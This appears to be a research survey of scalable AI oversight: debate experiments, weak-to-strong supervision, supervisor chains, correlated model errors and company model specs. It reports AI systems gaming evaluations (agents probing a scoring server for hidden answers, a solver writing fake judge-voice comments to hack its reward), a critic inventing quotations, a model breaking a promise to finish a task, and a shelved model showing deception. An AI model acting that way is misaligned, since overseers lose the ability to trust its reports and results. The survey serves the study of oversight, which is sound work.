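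More checks make a false claim less likely to get through, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true one by mistake. Suppose the person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time. A true claim then passes ten checks 82% of the time, but passes 50 only 36% of the time. If each check has a one in four chance of exposing a lie, as in the example of the studies, ten checks are enough to expose it 94% of the time. But if a schedule has 100 requirements and a single conflict, even 50 perfect checks would find the conflict only about 39% of the time. Human error therefore makes the problem of sensitive claims worse, because the claims that need the most checking also give people the most chances to make a mistake.

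Zhang and colleagues show that several small checks can be more reliable than one large check that takes the same effort, provided that each small check is much easier. But they assume, rather than measure, how reliable people are, and their simulations use language models on both sides. They also cite an experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judgments varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

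### Early experiments with human judges

Experiments can show whether people get any of the benefit that the theory predicts. Most early ones used reading comprehension. The debaters could see a story of several thousand words, while the judge could see only their arguments and the passages they quoted, which a program had verified. The experiments usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model or person argues for one answer, chosen at random to be right or wrong, and the judge asks questions. Consultancy resembles ordinary training on human ratings, where a rater sees one persuasive answer and no rebuttal.

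Short debates in 2022 did not help judges. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues hired about half of New York University's debate team to argue, as Michael recalls in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Their judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the possible answers.

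These are large gains, but the judges lacked only access to the story. Any of them could have settled the question by reading it, and every genuine quotation gave them part of the evidence. Their situation differs from that of a supervisor who is shown all of a superhuman system's work and still can't follow it. Michael says that later tests without a hidden text, which used weaker models as judges, did not give positive results.

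Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment came closer to that situation, because people with an unreliable assistant did better on specialised exam questions than the assistant did alone. But people can do better than their assistant without supervising it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which a simple method had seemed to help, and concluded that participants had probably answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted whatever the model wrote.

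In an invented example, a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 20 of them, including 6 that the model gets wrong. The person scores 76 by answering those 20 and copying the model's answers to the rest. This beats the model and can look like supervision, but the person has not examined any of the model's reasoning. If a newer model gets 95 right, including all 20 that the person knows, the person also scores 95 and contributes nothing, so the strategy fails once the model is more capable than the person at everything.

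### Growing surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments on simple ways to help people check a model's answers, and found no overall advantage for either. In the main experiment, participants researched the question online after seeing the model's answer. Afterwards they were more confident in the answer, even when it was wrong, with or without the extra help.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits an existing belief. Someone who has already read a plausible answer may search for its key terms, find pages that mention them, and take this as support. Many organisations tell staff to look things up before they approve a machine's output, but this result suggests that doing so can make people more certain without making them more accurate. Recchia and colleagues caution that their negative results apply only to the simple methods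 they tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

Debate might protect people from this bias, since one debater always has a reason to bring up the evidence the judge would have overlooked.

### What 507 people decided

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about each of ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. They recruited human judges so that roughly half began with a false general belief, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

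One pair of statements concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for research and then decided such flights were not viable. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued that the Concorde had carried passengers from 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement and rated their confidence before and after reading the debate, and were not allowed to look anything up.

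The study had 507 participants in five conditions, but its main comparison involves only 172 of them.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence, before and after (out of 100) | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

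Debate and consultancy corrected about the same share of people, but consultancy also talked many people out of a correct answer, which debate rarely did. Consultancy raised people's confidence more, without improving their accuracy. This combination, which Recchia and colleagues also found after online research, supports the view that hearing only one side is what misleads people.

The final accuracy of 57.6% is modest. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 judges, the difference could easily be luck. The debate group also happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. The gap between the two groups' final scores, about nine points, is small enough to be due to chance.

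Two further conditions in the study strengthen the case for debate. In both, people read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with others. With these people included, there were 324 judges, and their accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. This gain is smaller than the headline figure but much better supported, and it leaves the judges clearly above chance. The comparison with consultancy is not much more certain, because only 80 people were in the consultancy condition.

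Combining several judges helped further. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges of the same debate into threes and took a majority vote, the groups were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% if more confident judges had more weight. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right 75% of the time, but they made up only a little over a quarter of the sample. A company could act on confident verdicts and send the rest for further checks, as long as the debaters had not learned to make judges confident in wrong answers.

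The topics limit what the study can show about superhuman work. The questions were unfamiliar to most people but not difficult, and a person could have answered many of them with a minute of searching online. Once somebody mentions the Concorde, the judge needs no special skill to draw the right conclusion. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks. They also wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them.

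The debaters were not superhuman either. Claude Opus 4.5 knew more about these subjects than the judges did, but newer models have overtaken it, and nobody had trained it to win debates. It had also been trained to be truthful, so it may have been a poor advocate for claims it could recognise as false. A stronger model trained to win debates might argue the false side far better, but it might also be better at exposing lies. The study can't show which effect would be larger.

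### A test with debaters that no expert can match

Researchers have struggled to test supervision of superhuman systems because somebody has to know the right answers. Machine-checked proofs now offer a way around this. A laboratory could mix mathematical statements that unreleased proofs have shown to be true with similar statements that proofs have shown to be false. No person would know which were which, but the experimenters could use the proofs to mark every verdict.

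The judges would be professional mathematicians, working without a proof checker. One group would read debates between the strongest available models, trained to win, and another would question a single model that argued for an answer chosen at random. A third would see only the model's own answer. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any method with deferring to the model in this way, since a method that does no better adds no supervision. The test would need enough questions that the model gets wrong by itself, and the experimenters would count separately how often judges accepted false statements and how often they rejected true ones.

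Repeating all this with increasingly capable debaters would be the most informative step. If judges stayed as accurate or became more accurate as the debaters improved, that would be strong evidence that debate can work beyond human ability. If the judges accepted more false statements, debate would be failing where people most need it, however well it had worked with weaker models.

Mathematics would be a harsh test, because one hidden flaw can ruin an argument. A poor result might therefore reflect this sensitivity to single flaws, which Li and colleagues' rules exclude. The researchers should run the same comparison on questions where a single flaw matters less, such as which of two new materials will last longer, and have a laboratory test the answers afterwards. Experiments so far show that debate can help a judge reach better verdicts. Michael adds that, because developers want to train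 models on those verdicts, somebody also has to show that the trained models become more truthful.

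## Whether weaker machines can supervise stronger ones

Models write far more text and code than people could read, so developers have other models mark answers during training and watch for bad behaviour afterwards. The checking model is often older, smaller or cheaper than the one it checks. If this works, people could supervise very capable systems by verifying one model they understand and letting it help supervise the next. This is also easier to test than human supervision, because researchers can pair any two models on questions with known answers and hide the answers from both.

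### Learning from a worse teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a model can learn from a supervisor less capable than itself. The team, at OpenAI, used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. The method has three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak result.
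2. Train the large model on those labels, mistakes included. Its accuracy is the trained result.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, the best the large model could be expected to do.

The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(trained result − weak result) / (strong ceiling − weak result)

Suppose the small model scores 60, the large model scores 75 after learning from it, and the ceiling is 80. The large model has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the small model's score and the ceiling, or 75% of the gap. If it had only copied its teacher, it would have scored 60 and recovered nothing. Later work, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same three steps and formula.

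A student can beat its teacher in this way because it has already learned a good deal about the task. Training on large amounts of text, for example, gives a large language model some ability to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, so the supervisor's labels only have to show that this is the task. The supervisor's mistakes don't fit that distinction well, so they are harder to learn. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to memorise them.

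The results depended heavily on the task. On 22 standard language tests, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was nearly as good as they were, but almost nothing when it was much worse. Results were poorest for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, where students usually recovered about 10%. Human feedback training relies on this prediction, so it matters more than the language tests.

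Burns and colleagues improved some of these figures. One method rewarded the student model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. This raised the share recovered on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. The method works because the student's own answers are usually better than the supervisor's. If the student's answers were wrong, or its aims differed from the supervisor's, the same method would teach it to ignore correction.

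The experiment probably also makes the problem look easier than it is, because the large models had read a huge amount of human writing, including examples of competent people doing the tasks in question. Burns and colleagues point out that superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out, because there are no such examples of it. It would be harder still with a system like the planned superlearner, which would have read nothing and might have no concept matching what its supervisor's labels meant.

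### Claude agents look for a better method

Three years later, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

Each agent had its own workspace and a vague suggestion about where to start. It could propose a method, train models with it, and post its findings on a forum that the other agents read. It could also send the student's predictions to a server, which returned the share of the gap recovered. The agents could not see the correct answers, but there was no limit on how often they could request a score.

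Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result recovered 23% of the gap. The agents reached 97% after five days and a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. Many of their methods were simple. One trained the student on the half of the examples the teacher was most sure about, then on all of them at a slower rate, and recovered 68%. Giving the agents different starting points also helped. When all nine started without a suggestion, they soon settled on similar ideas and finished at almost three times the human score instead of four times.

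The agents also tried to raise the score in ways that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher:

- On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher.
- On coding problems, where the student had to predict whether a program was correct, agents simply ran the program.
- Some worked out hidden answers by changing a single prediction and asking for a new score. If the score went up, the new prediction was right.
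- Some trained the same model repeatedly with different random starting values and kept the luckiest version.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the team detected and disqualified the cheating entries. But the 97% is the best of many attempts on a test whose scores the agents could see, so some of it is probably luck or a close fit to that test.

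The methods' results on other tasks are therefore more informative. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. Their second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training systems, and the score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, that method recovered 78% on the original task. The 97% method may not have been tested at that scale.

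The agents also depended on a server that held the correct answers, which a supervisor of superhuman systems won't have. They improved by checking their ideas against a score the server calculated from those answers. Agents can search for methods on tasks people can mark, but the methods may not carry over to tasks nobody can mark, and transfer was the least reliable part of the study.

A follow-up had more success with this. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The chosen methods still helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced safety researchers had contributed ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven.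 But the 28 researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how it did, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. To prevent cheating, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code for each method before it ran. This is a sensible precaution, but it assumes that one copy of a model will detect what another copy got wrong.

### Debate with a model as judge

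Debate gave human judges some protection against one-sided arguments, and developers would like to use it with model judges, which can decide millions of cases. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested it on programming problems and on grid puzzles that require inferring a rule. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. Another copy of that model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The comparison condition had no critic. The judges could see the whole problem, unlike those in many earlier experiments.

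The score in the last column averages how well the judge identified right answers and how well it identified wrong ones, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Solved alone by strong model | Solved alone by judge | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +7 to +14 points, depending on the prompt |
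| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | +14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | +16 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1 point (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | No change |

The critic helped in three of the five pairs. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said, for example by running through a counterexample. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objections without testing them. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one. Seeing the critic's opinion apparently led the judge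 to do less checking of its own, much as automation bias does with people.

The experiment tested only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it can't show which condition matters more. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, and that alone might explain their success. Still, the practical advice to measure both conditions before relying on a critic is easy for a developer to follow. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single objection from the critic produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no difference.

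In the successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's, so the judge had in effect relied on the critic's judgment. That is useful if the critic is honest, and this one was free to take whichever side it believed. But the supervision was about as good as the critic, which was a copy of the model being supervised.

Results from other model judges were less encouraging. Carro and colleagues showed the debates from their human experiment to several models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% before reading the debates to 90% after. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and most other models' accuracy hardly changed. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72% to 48%, which is no better than guessing.

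Panels of seven judges were no more accurate than panels of three, but it seemed to matter whether the judges differed. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was alone in having the right answer abandoned it during discussion 26% of the time, while a judge who was alone in having a wrong answer switched to the right one only 18% of the time. In panels of different models, these figures were almost exactly reversed. The researchers had told the judges what to believe at the start, which may have made some of them less likely than usual to change their answers.

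### When the debaters learn to win

All of those judges assessed finished models. Training is a harder test, because a model rewarded for convincing the judge has thousands of chances to learn what fools it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning with feedback from a model instead of a person.) They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training.

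In the ordinary version, the solver writes a solution, the judge votes on it eight times, and the solver's reward is the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, who argues that the solution is wrong and receives the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

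Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to write comments in the judge's voice, as if the judge had already reached a verdict. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written checks shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

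That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or 45%, of the gap, a gain of only about two percentage points. The 45% can't be compared with the figures of Burns and colleagues, because this gap is measured from training without a critic and theirs from the weak model's own score. The stability is the more valuable result, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so can't know when to stop.

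The critic also had to be restrained. When Kenton and colleagues set no length limit, its objections grew longer until it won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. They had to limit it to between 50 and 150 words, which also prevented it from explaining subtle errors properly. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such limits, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge.

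Telling the critic to be honest had no lasting effect. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for defeating them, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Reward also overrode instructions when the solver was told to give wrong answers, since it soon learned to ignore this and solve the problems. The solver's result is somewhat reassuring, but a prompt influences a model much less than an aim acquired in training does.

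In a side experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to reward the critic for classifying solutions itself, and it learned to do so accurately. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the truth. This is the most troubling result, because a strong model may know that an answer is wrong and still be unable to convince a weaker judge, which would limit what any form of debate can achieve.

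The difference in ability was also small. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself, only eight points less than even the best debate-trained solver, and both came from the same family of models. This is good evidence that one model can supervise a slightly better one in mathematics, and supporters of scalable oversight hope to cover larger gaps in ability by repeating such steps.

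### The odds along a chain

Leike and colleagues hoped that a trusted system could help people supervise a slightly stronger one, which would then help with the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often such a chain would succeed. They treated supervision as a contest and gave each side an Elo rating, as Go players have. If the supervisor has rating G and the system trying to get past it has rating H, the supervisor wins with probability

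1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A supervisor wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, about 9% when it is rated 400 points lower, and about 91% when it is rated 400 points higher.

How much better a generally stronger model is at deception or detection depends on the task. Engels and colleagues therefore took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and worked out separate ratings for how well it attacked and defended in four games. From the relationship between the general and game ratings, they estimated how often supervision would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher in general ability than its supervisor.

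| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The 51.7% for debate is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. It is far higher than the other three figures, but in those games a player acting at random would almost never win. All four figures already assume the best number of intermediate supervisors.

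Intermediate supervisors help only if supervising is easier than escaping. Suppose that a supervisor has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. Against a system 400 points stronger, the advantage cancels out and the supervisor wins 50% of the time. With one extra supervisor halfway between them in ability, each step has a 200-point advantage and succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. Using four steps lowers the total to 52%, because there are more chances to fail. If supervisors have no advantage over equally capable opponents, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

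By the same arithmetic, a long chain can be unreliable even when each step is quite reliable. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of five steps succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For the whole chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

Multiplying like this assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. If the same weakness decided the outcome every time, the steps would succeed or fail together, and the chain could be as reliable as a single step, at 90%. If the failures never coincided, the chain's reliability would be 50%. More seriously, the 90% would come from tests on the early steps, where people can still check the results, and it may not hold for later ones. A chain also doesn't recover by itself, because once a supervisor has approved a system that deceived it, that system becomes the next supervisor.

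Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are rough. Models played the deceptive roles because the prompt asked them to, the researchers tested single steps and calculated the rest, and the models they used are now well behind the best. Some of the trends were also better for oversight than the table suggests. Stronger models were better at judging debates but not at misleading judges. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often because more of their sabotaged programs worked, not because they hid the flaws better.

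Burns and colleagues tried a chain in which each model labelled examples for a larger one, with two intermediate sizes between the weakest and the strongest. The chain helped considerably on chess puzzles, where the weakest model had failed to supervise the strongest directly. It helped only a little on the language tests and not at all with predicting people's preferences. Chains seem to help when a model can supervise a slightly larger one but not a much larger one, and developers would have to check whether that holds for each kind of task.

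### When two models make the same mistake

A second model adds nothing if it is wrong whenever the first one is. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

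Suppose one model checks another, and each accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, close to what Gorbett and colleagues measured, both would accept it 3.7% of the time, so the checker would miss 37% of the first model's errors instead of 10%.

The correlation also seems to grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend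 and warns that models' mistakes are becoming more alike just as people find them harder to spot and rely more on other models to catch them.

Better models make fewer mistakes, so the total number of undetected errors need not rise. Suppose each model now accepts only 5% of false claims, but the correlation has doubled to 0.6. Both accept the same false claim 3.1% of the time, slightly less than the 3.7% before, but the checker now misses 62% of the other model's errors. A company that counted only undetected errors would see a small improvement and might not notice that its checker had become much less useful.

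Using a checker from a different company may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read each model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate checker would usually help more than choosing an unrelated one. A different kind of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two specialised marking models tended to make the same errors as ordinary language models.

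Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both has contradicted itself, and if two models both accept the same pair, they share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum for how often the two models are wrong together. But the check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, and models trained to be consistent make more of their errors this way.

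Shared errors cause a further problem when the judge is the weaker model. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models' answers. The judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong where its own were mistaken. Training on such marks would penalize a stronger model for some of its correct answers.

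Models may also favour their own work. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues in which model judges preferred text they had written. A company that let a model choose between its own draft and an employee's could end up with the worse one. Using a related model as the judge may not remove the bias, since Kim and colleagues found that some judges greatly overrated models made by the same company.

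### Overseers that only predict

The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment bluffed because it earned reward by winning. Some researchers would avoid this by using overseers that aren't agents, meaning they answer questions but don't pursue goals. The best-known proposal is the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would form theories to explain what it observes and use them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It would not try to please anyone or change anything.

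Such a system could act as a guardrail for an agent by estimating, before each action, the probability that the action would cause serious harm. A simple program would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. Because the overseer would gain nothing from approving a harmful action, it would have no incentive to collude with the agent against its supervisors. It would also report its uncertainty, whereas a debater has an incentive to sound sure.

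The limit would have to be very low. If it were one in 10,000 and an agent took 10,000 actions a day, each just within the limit, the guardrail would let through about one harmful action a day on average. People would also have to define serious harm, which is Wiener's problem of stating a purpose exactly.

An overseer without goals can still make mistakes. The classifiers that Gorbett and colleagues used to read models' activations are a very simple kind of non-agentic overseer, since each only estimates whether a claim is true. Two of them accepted the same false claim 9% of the time, compared with 13% for the models' written answers. The rate was lower only because the classifiers were more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers. An agent trained against such an overseer could also learn which actions are more harmful than the overseer estimates,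 as Kenton and colleagues' solver learned what convinced its judge.

The overseer would also have to understand the agent's actions well enough to predict their results, so it might need to be nearly as capable as the agent. Somebody could then turn the overseer into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. The proposal is most convincing as a way to remove the danger of an overseer with aims of its own, but it still needs evidence that a pure predictor can keep up with a system trained to act.

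### Testing a whole chain

Most of this evidence concerns one supervisor and one model, but a chain in which each model supervises the next could fail even if every pair in it had looked sound. Researchers could test this with five models of increasing ability, each trained with only the previous model as judge, on tasks whose answers the researchers know but the models don't. They would compare the last model with two others of the same size, one trained on the correct answers and one supervised directly by the weakest model. If the chain recovered most of the performance gap between those two, and still did so with more models added, that would be good evidence that errors do not build up.

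In some runs, the researchers would also have to secretly train one of the middle models in the chain to approve a particular kind of harmful answer, then see whether later models inherited the flaw and whether anything exposed it. This would test the independence assumption directly, because they could compare how often the whole chain failed with the figure they got by multiplying the probabilities for the separate steps.

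To be 95% confident that a step in the chain works at least 98% of the time, researchers would need about 150 independent trials without a failure, and a chain of five such steps could still fail up to 10% of the time. The trials would also have to include tasks from fields where nobody had tuned the method, because the Claude agents' methods did worst on tasks other than the one they were developed on. For work that no person can mark, researchers could have the chain make predictions, such as which of several new drugs will pass a trial, and wait for the results. If the chain were much less accurate on these predictions than on the marked tasks, extending the chain further would not be safe.

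## Who is responsible for supervision in companies and in law

Even if one model can supervise the next, somebody has to set the rules, read the results and stop the work when something looks wrong. The companies that build the strongest systems currently do most of this themselves, under standards they wrote. The main European law on human supervision doesn't apply yet, and its drafters were thinking of slower machines.

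### What companies tell their models about authority

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published by OpenAI on 29 October 2026, describes the document's reorganisation around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within what both allow. The highest-ranking instructions come only from the Spec.

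Under the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should also support people who try to oversee, correct or shut them down. They should make their actions easy to follow, report signs that their supervision has broken down, and raise any disagreement openly. They may not get round a prohibition by having another system take the forbidden step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and welcomed this section.

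The Spec also covers cases where the model knows better than the person. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". This is OpenAI's answer to Wiener's comparison with a clever slave, since the person still decides even if the model is more intelligent. Mowshowitz objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about hard cases.

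Microsoft published a 37-page draft code for its own models on 14 September 2026. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the code aims to keep people in meaningful control and will guide development from 2027. THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task if it can finish only by working around the rules.

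That last rule is easy to test. The promise test posed a similar choice, and o3's late checkpoint usually broke its promise in order to finish the task. Only tests like this can show whether training has produced the behaviour a company describes in its written code. Microsoft has asked for comments on its draft, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance for companies on writing such documents.

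### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

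In this case supervision changed the outcome. The model did badly on a test, and people with the authority to act on the result did so even though it hurt the company. That is better evidence of human control than any written rules. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so the episode shows that a company can stop itself, not that anyone else could have stopped it.

A company that holds back a model's release can still use the model internally. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that AI companies use their newest models before releasing them, and that some recent high-profile incidents involved unreleased models. Rules that apply only when a product goes on sale would not cover these models.

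Anthropic raised a related concern in its share-offering filing of 2 November 2026, warning that development could outpace safeguards. Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. Still, a company seeking investors has little reason to exaggerate the dangers of its own product.

### More work than people can read

Supervisors may run out of time long before the work becomes too difficult for them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

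So more than half of these tasks still went wrong or needed help, and somebody had to find out which. Suppose a team gives its agents 100 tasks and spends half an hour checking each result. If 46 succeed, the team finds 54 failures in 50 hours, or about one an hour. If 90 succeed, it finds only 10, or one every five hours. As the agents improve, checking becomes more tedious and seems less worthwhile, although a single missed failure could matter just as much.

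Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work by August 2026. "Leading" means that the model does most of a task from a brief request while a person supervises and approves the result. A person can do that without understanding the result. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has written that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of such research.

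*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* looks for the same trend in code from more than 2,000 open projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's output rose by 183%. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate for code with no trace of AI, and to 36% for code with signs of it. A rough estimate from multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers write about as many comments per contributor as before, perhaps slightly more, but spread them over about three times as much code.

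Fewer comments per line don't necessarily mean less care, since machine-written code may be wordier or have fewer small faults. People still formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use, the same share as in 2024. Open projects may also differ from the leading companies. The figures are a reason to study code review inside those companies, where outsiders can't count the comments.

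The design of the agents may make the problem worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that companies tell users to double-check an agent's work but give them almost none of the tools they need to do so. They want developers to give the supervisor's needs as much weight as the agent's abilities.

### Examining the staff instead of the code

Comprehension audits were proposed in October 2026 to deal with this volume. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models, rather than read all the code. They would ask the people responsible for it to explain it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results would answer for all of it, however much AI had done.

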